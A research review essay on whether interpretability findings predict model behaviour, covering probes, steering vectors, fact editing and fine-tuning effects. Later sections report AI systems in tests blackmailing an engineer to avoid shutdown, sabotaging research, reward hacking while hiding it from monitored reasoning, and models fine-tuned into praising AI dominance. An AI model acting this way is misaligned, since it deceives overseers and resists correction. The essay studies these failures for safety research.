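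ARC also hopes to detect when a network gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, for example because it has found a way to deceive its overseers. Winer says he can't explain how this would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. ARC also has no non-trivial case in which it fully understands how to identify a network's structure and use it to improve an estimate. Winer expects that finding good small examples would be a big step forward, and says it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing to find them.

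## Do findings about a network's internals predict what it does on new inputs?

Complete explanations exist only for very small networks, but a partial explanation would still be useful if it predicted how a network behaves on untested inputs. Most tests instead check whether changing some activations changes the output as expected, usually on inputs similar to the training data.

### Two rules for brackets

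Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it contains as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule adds that, reading from the left, the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position j in a string of length n, the nesting rule requires

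$$o(n)=c(n)\quad\text{and}\quad o(j)\ge c(j)\ \text{ for every } j$$

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule, such as this one:

| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The third bracket breaks the nesting rule, so a network that follows that rule should reject the string, while one that only counts brackets should accept it.

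All the networks were at least 99 percent accurate on ordinary strings. On the new strings, 66 of them accepted everything, 28 rejected at least 90 percent, and many fell in between. This is another case of underspecification, since changing only the random seed sometimes changed the rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points. Another 18 networks classified the new strings by their first bracket alone, although that rule could not have given them 99 percent accuracy on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned this rule early in training and later learned to override it only on ordinary strings.

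To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues looked at its attention heads while it processed ordinary strings. They call a head hierarchical if its amount of attention separates violations, the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, from all other positions in at least 80 percent of the strings that contain both kinds. Among networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject most of the new strings. However, 32 percent of the networks that rejected most of the new strings had no hierarchical head.

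The researchers also compared this method with others on networks that weren't used for fitting. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Information used | New networks, familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
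| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Other attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings here are the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. When other networks with the same settings were available, comparing a network with them predicted its rule better than examining its internals did. The internals were more useful when the settings were new, but the predictions were only moderately good.

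### Heads that predict a rule without supporting it

Li and colleagues next tested whether the hierarchical heads helped the networks follow the nesting rule. These heads were of two main kinds. A *violation-detecting* head always attends more to violations than to other positions. A *sign-matching* head attends to violations if the last bracket is at a violation, and otherwise attends to the other positions. In the string above, a violation-detecting head would attend mostly to the third bracket, and a sign-matching head to the other five.

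Violation-detecting heads and sign-matching heads were about equally good signs that a network followed the nesting rule. The researchers then ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This made networks with violation-detecting heads worse at following the rule, as expected, but made networks with sign-matching heads better at it. Ablating one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions.

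Sign-matching heads seem to work against the behaviour they predict, unlike a falling barometer, which predicts a storm but has no effect on it. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or that they may be useful on ordinary strings but malfunction on new ones.

The researchers found this improvement when they classified heads by how the heads behaved on the new strings. When they used behaviour on ordinary strings instead, ablating either kind of head tended to reduce rule-following. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones. The heads that interfere with the rule are therefore not quite the same as those that could have been identified in advance, which weakens the case that a pattern seen only on ordinary data can predict a behaviour while suppressing it.

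It is more certain that ablation on ordinary data was a poor guide to what the heads did on new data. Flattening all the attention reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and its effects on ordinary and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only ordinary strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Perhaps other parts of the network compensate on ordinary strings but fail to do so on new ones.

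The second experiment used 79 small language models that had learned to turn English statements into questions. A model should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These were always the same word in the training data, but they differ in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

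In 59 of the models, an attention head in the first three layers reliably attended to the main auxiliary in ordinary sentences. The reported figures imply that about 45 of these 59 models mostly moved the main auxiliary in the new sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. Ablating the heads changed almost nothing on ordinary or new sentences, so as far as ablation could show, the heads predicted the behaviour without supporting or suppressing it. Li and colleagues describe the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, and don't claim it is typical.

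### Predicting a language model's mistakes

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares three sources of information for predicting whether Meta's Llama 3 8B would answer a given question correctly: the model's confidence, activations chosen without regard to their causal role, and activations that carried a causal variable according to interchange interventions (swaps of activations between inputs).

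One task was to complete sentences like the earlier one about Juana, Kristi and the mango, where the right answer is one of two names. The causal variable is whether the right answer is the first name or the second. In *counterfactual simulation*, the researchers take the activations that carry this variable from a new prompt and insert them into several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. If the model answered the new prompt with the first name in that prompt, it should also answer each altered prompt with the first name in that one. If it often doesn't, it probably did not compute the position properly for the new prompt, and its answer there is probably wrong.

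The table gives the AUROC for predicting correct answers on this task and on another, in which the model decides whether a price falls within a given range. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt.

| Test | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, ordinary | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Prices, different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
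| Names, ordinary | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Names, different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The probe was the best of the three on ordinary price questions, but it was little better than guessing after a change in the currency format, which does not affect the answer. Across five tasks and ten such changes, counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in eight cases.

Its advantage was smaller where researchers knew less about the mechanism. On ordinary multiple-choice questions covering many school and university subjects, it did no better than the model's confidence. Features with stronger causal effects in swaps generally predicted errors better, but some features in early layers had almost perfect swap scores and predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these features easily whether or not it then answers correctly.

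The two studies differ in nearly everything except their interest in new inputs.

| | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 270 bracket classifiers, 79 small language models | Mainly one large language model |
| Prediction | Which rule a network will follow | Whether one answer is right |
| Data from inside the network | Attention on ordinary inputs | Activations on the new input itself |
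| Test of causal role | Flattening attention | Swapping activations between inputs |

The two sets of results are compatible. Huang and colleagues show that, within one model, causal features usually predict errors better than other features do. Li and colleagues show that a feature can distinguish between networks even if ablating it has no effect or the opposite effect, but they didn't test whether causal features would have predicted the rule better. In discussing their results, Huang and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that only features the model uses can be reliable signals of its behaviour. The question-forming models are evidence against this as a general claim, although a failed ablation can't prove that a model makes no use of a head.

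Huang's method also has to run the model on the new input before it can judge the answer, so although it can flag a doubtful answer, it can't be used to predict which kinds of question the model will answer badly.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes on shifted data

For most behaviours of large models, nobody has proposed an algorithm to test. Researchers have instead asked whether the directions they find in activations keep their meaning on new data. Sparse autoencoders seemed promising because, if each of their directions stands for one concept, a probe that uses only a few relevant directions should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

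*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on 113 classification tasks, eight of which had a shifted version. On the shifted data, probes that used sparse autoencoders often did worse than ordinary probes on the raw activations. One direction in Google's Gemma 2 9B, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When the text was translated into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the direction did not respond to the French phrase at all. Anyone who relied on the label to mean that the direction represented the concept in every language would have been wrong.

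In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and tested the probes on others. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 even on the new jailbreaks. Probes that used about 20 sparse autoencoder directions did almost perfectly on data like their training data but noticeably worse on new data.

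This was partly because the autoencoders lost information. A linear probe trained on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored only 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activations for familiar data, but 0.048 lower for new data. The researchers decided to deprioritize research on sparse autoencoders, partly because of these results. They did find the autoencoders useful for checking datasets. For example, the autoencoders revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, a difference that a probe could have exploited.

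The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that this was not a fair test, because it measures whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce probes that do. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding to decide which directions a probe may use. Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied that if linear probes can detect harmful intent and sparse autoencoders can't, that still counts against the autoencoders. Smith and colleagues conceded that they had become less sure whether an ideal autoencoder should do better.

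The objection has some force. These probes also predict a label people gave the text, such as "harmful", rather than what the model will do with the text. A direction might correspond to a slightly different concept that the model does use, in which case it would predict the label poorly but could still predict the model's behaviour well.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that a change to how sparse autoencoders are trained helped on shifted data, but that probes on raw activations still did better. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that linear probes can also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must let their directions overlap, which can make a concept hard for a linear probe to separate in combinations that the training data lacked. Sparse autoencoders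 have done better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used them to identify individual prompts that differ from familiar data, and found that such differences can go along with worse performance.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, tested probes that predict whether a model's answers are reliable. They trained more than 2,000 probes, making the training data increasingly different from the test data. On their scale, 1 is as good as knowing how correct each answer is, and 0 is chance. For short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 on familiar data, 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.26 after training on one other question-answering dataset. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 and required no training.

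A probe on the top layer scored only slightly worse on familiar data, at 0.54, but fell to −0.12 on the same shifted test. As with underspecified image classifiers, the usual test did little to show which probe would fail. Probes that the researchers trained directly on the new data could still work well, so the activations still contained the relevant information. But the relation between the activations and the correctness of the answers had changed, so it was not invariant.

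Some probes keep working on new kinds of input. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes one that detects when a model mixes up which items in a prompt belong together. Without retraining, it still outperformed the model's confidence by an average of 0.1 when the vocabulary, the irrelevant text or the amount of interference changed. The task stayed the same in these tests and in Huang's experiments, whereas Stacey and colleagues often changed the dataset or the task. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports problems using probes on long inputs and multi-turn conversations, which are common in practice.

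### A visual illusion for a language model

A mechanism can also suggest which new inputs to try. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With a space, the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. The word "tin" would fit, because it would bring the line to only 46. The model receives tokens without information about their length, so it has to learn how long each one is.

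The researchers found that attention heads in the first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left, and the model then combines this estimate with the length of the predicted next word. The model stores the count along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, although a linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that stores the count with its average value for a different count, the model's prediction of whether to start a new line changed.

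The counting heads normally attend to the previous line break. But the researchers found that in files that record changes to computer code, these heads sometimes attend to the characters "@@", which can mark a place where the count should restart. This suggested that "@@" might confuse the model in ordinary prose. When the researchers inserted it into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer reliably predicted a line break.

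To check whether any odd characters would have the same effect, they tried 180 different two-character sequences. Most had a moderate effect and left a line break as the most likely prediction. A few others, mostly related to code, also badly disrupted the prediction. Sequences that diverted more of the counting heads' attention tended to disrupt it more.

Here the mechanism led to a prediction that few people would have made from the model's behaviour alone, but the prediction was qualitative. The researchers did not calculate how far the probability of a line break would fall, and they found "@@" by watching the heads process code, not by deriving it from the model's parameters. The mechanism was also unusually clear, and the researchers suggest that this may be because the model performs the task so well.

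### Causal faithfulness or prediction

Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour on new inputs should be a goal of interpretability in its own right, even when the explanation is not causally faithful. They appeal to instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories aim to predict observations and need not describe hidden reality. They also question whether interventions deserve their special status. Editing a gene with CRISPR can trigger a cell's defences against cancer, and the cells that survive may be unusual in ways that mislead the experiment. Ablation likewise puts a network into a state it may never reach by itself.

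The main objection is that a correlation is an unreliable guide to changing a network. Strengthening the sign-matching heads to make a bracket network follow the nesting rule might well have the opposite effect. A correlation across networks is also a fitted model, so it can fail for networks unlike those researchers have checked. The hierarchical heads predicted behavior less well under new training settings, and nobody knows how well they would predict it in a very different design.

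*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that explanations should meet both standards. It imagines a translation model in whose training data all the men are doctors and all the doctors are men. One neuron makes the model choose masculine words in Spanish. Changing the neuron would confirm this effect, but could not show whether the neuron responds to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Because the two always occur together in the training data, researchers need inputs that mention female doctors or men who are not doctors to tell which one the neuron responds to.

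New inputs can therefore help researchers choose when several explanations pass the same interventions, as they often do. Huang and colleagues suggest that if two candidate features do about equally well in swaps, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts the model's errors on new inputs. This adds a second test to the causal one, and an explanation fitted too closely to familiar data is likely to fail the second test.

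Li's approach is harder to apply to large models. The bracket experiment worked because the researchers knew both rules in advance, could write strings on which the rules disagreed, and had hundreds of networks for checking whether the heads were a reliable sign of which rule a network followed. Researchers studying a large language model usually have only one or a few versions of it, and often don't know which rules it might be following.

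## Why is it hard to foresee what steering or retraining a large model will do?

Predicting how a network will behave on new inputs is even harder after someone has changed it. People mostly change large language models by adding something to the activations while the model runs or by fine-tuning the parameters. They can run the altered model and look at the result, but only on the inputs they think of trying.

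### Steering vectors

A *steering vector* is a fixed direction that researchers add to a network's activations to push its behaviour one way. The usual recipe starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they display the behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives an example about impatience. The prompt offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One version ends with the impatient answer already filled in, and the other with the patient one. The researcher runs the model on both versions, records the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at one layer, and averages the differences over N such pairs:

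$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\big)$$

When the model answers a new question, the researcher replaces that layer's activations h with h + as, where a is the strength. A positive a should make the model more impatient, and a negative a more patient. To measure the effect, the researcher compares the model's scores for the two answers before the model turns them into probabilities.

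A small push tells us the slope of the effect near a = 0, but the later layers are nonlinear, so the effect needn't stay proportional to the strength. Suppose that the true effect on the difference between the two scores is

$$a - 0.25a^2$$

The slope at zero is 1, so someone who knew only the slope would predict an effect of a.

| Strength a | True effect | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|
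| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |

The estimate is nearly right at 0.5 and twice the true effect at 2. At 4 it predicts a large effect when there is none, and beyond that the vector pushes the model the wrong way. Measuring the curvature near zero as well would solve the problem in this example, but a real network's response could bend again at larger values. Strong steering can also damage the model in other ways. Braun cites earlier work in which large values of a made a model's writing worse.

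The standard measure of steering would not detect the curvature. Braun scores each concept by trying seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, averaging the effect over many prompts, and taking the slope of the best-fitting straight line. For the curve above, that slope is exactly 1, because the squared term is the same for a and −a and so doesn't affect the slope. A concept whose effect was proportional to the strength could get the same score.

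### How reliable steering is

Averages over many prompts also hide how often steering goes wrong. Braun tested 36 concepts on Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs of training prompts to compute each vector and 500 other prompts to test it. On average the vectors worked, but for about a third of the test prompts they moved the model away from the intended answer. The share ranged from 3 percent for some concepts to 50 percent for others. For the six concepts easiest to steer, the average effect multiplied the odds of the intended answer by 8 to 23, depending on how the training prompts were written, but the vectors still moved the model the wrong way on 9.5 to 22.5 percent of prompts.

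Braun found that the geometry of the activations partly predicted which concepts would be hard to steer. Suppose that two pairs of prompts give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), which points in nearly the same direction as both. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long, but they mostly cancel, so their average is only (1, 0). A steering vector computed from the second set would push every example in a direction that suits none of them very well. For the concepts easiest to steer, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, while for the hardest they were more than four times as long. Concepts also tended to be easier to steer when the two sets of activations overlapped less along the steering direction.

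Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, to see whether better prompts would make the unreliable concepts easier to steer. No style was clearly best. The seven vectors for a given concept could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86 (1 is the same direction, 0 is perpendicular). Yet concepts that were hard to steer with one style tended to be hard with the others. This suggests that the difficulty comes mainly from how the model represents the concept, which a single direction may describe badly. These results are also a reason not to treat any one vector for impatience as the model's own representation of it.

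Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a similar warning sign in six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best measure was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The ratio is the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the activations within each of the two sets of examples. Anyone can calculate it before steering the model. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounted for about 58 percent of the variation. In each of the six models, the correlation was between 0.69 and 0.82.

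To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the concept. A high ratio usually meant that the computed vector was close to the true direction (the rank correlation was 0.91). This is a plausible explanation for the result in real models, but they caution that their evidence from those models is only correlational, and that they tested only multiple-choice questions. The ratio also describes a whole dataset. Researchers can use it to predict that a concept will be hard to steer, but not to identify the prompts on which steering will backfire or the strength at which the effect will level off.

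### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers who want to change one piece of a model's knowledge often begin by looking for where the model stores it. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced a way to do this called *causal tracing*. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added noise to the activations for "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations in one place at a time. The restorations that did most to bring back "Seattle" were mainly in the middle layers, so they developed a method to edit the parameters there. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stored the fact.

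If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best in the layer where tracing gives the strongest result for that fact. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found practically no relation between tracing results and editing success. Some layers were better to edit than others, but the same layers were better for nearly all facts, whatever tracing showed. They then tried other kinds of edit that resembled tracing more closely. In the most favourable case, using the tracing results together with the choice of layer explained only about 3 percent more of the variation in success than using the choice of layer alone.

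One possible reason is that each layer of a transformer adds something to a running total. Suppose one layer adds 3 points in favour of "Seattle" and a later layer adds 1. We can change the answer by editing the later layer to subtract 5 points instead, even though the earlier layer contributed most of the original support. Tracing shows which activations are enough to restore the old answer, so it may not identify all the parameters that could be edited to produce a new one.

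Researchers had identified a set of attention heads that seemed to be responsible for truthful answers, partly because changing them made a model more truthful. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch found that the best possible changes to randomly chosen heads could work about as well. The success of the original edit was therefore weak evidence that the heads first identified were responsible for truthful answers.

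Knowing the right mechanism can still help. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo, Aaquib Syed and colleagues distinguished the parts of a model that look up a fact about an athlete from those that turn the result into an answer. Edits to the lookup parts were harder to undo by retraining and held up better when the question took a different form, though edits elsewhere could look just as successful on the original question. An editor therefore has to decide what an edit should survive before choosing where to make it. Even a successful edit may not carry over to facts that follow from it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy, but Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that edited models often fail to make such changes.

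In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) at Anthropic looked at two directions that were both active when a model answered "What is the color of grass?" Both responded to text about green and favoured words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

To explain the difference, Goel and colleagues examined which later directions each one tends to influence. The direction with no effect was connected mostly to directions for writing colours as computer codes. They used this partial account of the mechanism to predict that the direction would matter for a prompt they had not yet tried, "What is the hex value of green?" Suppressing it did change the answer, from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

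Anthropic then tested how accurate such predictions are. It collected ten groups of three to five similar directions, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt, and asked a language model to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the right direction always comes first, and random ranking would average 0.5. With examples of the text that activates each direction, the ranker scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. With all the information about later connections and favoured words, it scored 0.355. The experiment is small and Anthropic presents it as preliminary, but it shows that the usual description of a direction reveals little about what will happen when someone changes it.

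### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning changes many parameters at once, and developers usually choose only the training examples. The best-known case of an unexpected result comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI.

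The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also began saying that AI should enslave humans, praising dictators and giving dangerous advice. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning they showed harmful aims or values that its developers did not intend. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 percent.

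The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, the model did not become broadly misaligned. The assistant's replies were the same in both datasets, so the misalignment seems to have depended on what those replies implied about the assistant.

Before publishing, the team showed AI researchers a list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results very surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans. The survey is useful evidence because people who already know a result tend to overestimate how easily they could have predicted it.

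In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after this kind of training. They found a direction that was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Their explanation is that the model had already learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and training on insecure code made it do so more often.

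That doesn't explain why the model changed its general character instead of just learning to write bad code. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied this question in models they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model became generally misaligned. Training had an inductive bias towards the general solution because it achieved a lower loss than the narrow one for a parameter change of the same size, and small random changes to the parameters disrupted it less.

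These studies make emergent misalignment much less mysterious, and their interventions are good evidence that the directions they found have real effects. But the explanations came after emergent misalignment had been discovered, and neither lets anyone calculate from a new dataset and a model's parameters what percentage of answers will be misaligned. Soligo and colleagues compared the efficiency of the two solutions by training models to find them.

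*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, comes closer to forecasting the effects of fine-tuning. They computed steering vectors for traits such as "evil" and flattery. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how much further the responses in the training data lay along each vector than the model's own responses to the same prompts. Datasets with a larger difference tended to produce more of the trait, even when they did not appear to be about it. A developer could use this measurement to screen data before training. However, the relation is fitted, was tested on two fairly small models, and covers only the traits that researchers chose to measure.

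### Training on reasons

Developers have the opposite problem when they train a model to behave well, because they want the effect to spread. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average across three such tests.

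The obvious remedy, fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves properly, had surprisingly little effect. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning worked better. The researchers then tried very different conversations, in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
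|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations looked least like the tests, since the assistant faced no temptation in them and took no actions. Yet training on them produced test scores as good as the best of the similar scenarios did, with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of automated audits. Training on similar scenarios improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour on held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more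 often than later models did.

Knowing the type of data was not enough to predict the result. The researchers generated the advice in several stages, and in the last one Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without that stage, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, almost as high as with no extra training. Surprisingly, adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations also made the model behave better when it acted autonomously, even though the conversations never required the tools.

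Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original failure. Two were that something in Claude's later training had encouraged bad behaviour. The third was that safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when Claude had to act on its own it relied on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. They favour the third, partly because the model behaved worse in the tests when the assistant in the story was not called Claude.

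If that is right, training on different stories should help. The researchers had a model write fiction about AI systems that act well, without asking for stories about blackmail, and training on it reduced misbehaviour in the tests. They also gave reasons to expect that documents about the constitution would help. In one experiment, training on a large set of such documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Their explanation led them to new interventions that worked. They could use it to predict the direction of the change, but they found the size of the change and the best mixture of data by trying many versions.

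Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also found training methods whose benefits spread. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the effects of safety training aren't always narrow. But the agents found their methods by repeatedly training a model and measuring the results, so they didn't need to foresee which ones would carry over. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best.

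Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities, partly because it needs to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team used to concentrate on the long-term aim of fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

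### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which developers can check for *reward hacking*. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score in training through a shortcut its developers did not want, such as changing a program's tests so that they pass. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

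A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

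If those signs are a fair measure of the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement, even though the number of hacks had risen.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Google also did a similar run in which the process that set the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change.

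The direction of the effect was foreseeable. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found that penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning could lead it to hide them and keep hacking. The direction can also be predicted without knowing the network's mechanism, since a penalty on words pushes the model to change its words. But neither this argument nor the earlier experiment is enough to predict the figure of 36.4 percent, or how much of the effect would come from fewer hacks and how much from fewer mentions. Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such penalty. Lindsey notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

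### A theorem about retraining

Researchers have proved that one surprising effect of retraining must occur under a certain condition. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences that did not fit a strict format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. Although fine-tuned only on numbers, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

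The theorem concerns a teacher and a student that start with the same parameters. Suppose that the teacher takes one small training step, Δ_T, which lowers some loss, such as a measure of how little it likes owls. The student then trains to copy the teacher's outputs on some other input. If J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. One small step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

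$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

where η is the step size. Multiplying this by the teacher's step gives

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the student never moves against the teacher's step. The teacher moved in the direction of steepest descent on its loss, so any small student step that has a positive dot product with the teacher's step also lowers that loss. The argument holds even if the input has nothing to do with owls.

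We can check this with a model that has two parameters and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and training moves the teacher to (0.1, 0.2). On the input (1, 1), the teacher outputs 0.3 and the student outputs 0. With η = 0.1, copying moves the student to (0.03, 0.03), and the dot product of the two steps is 0.009, which is positive. If the student starts at (1, 0) instead, its output is 0.7 higher than the teacher's. Copying then changes its parameters by (−0.07, −0.07), and the dot product is −0.021, so the student moves against the teacher's step. On the input (2, −1), a student that starts at (0, 0) does not move, because the teacher's output is also 0.

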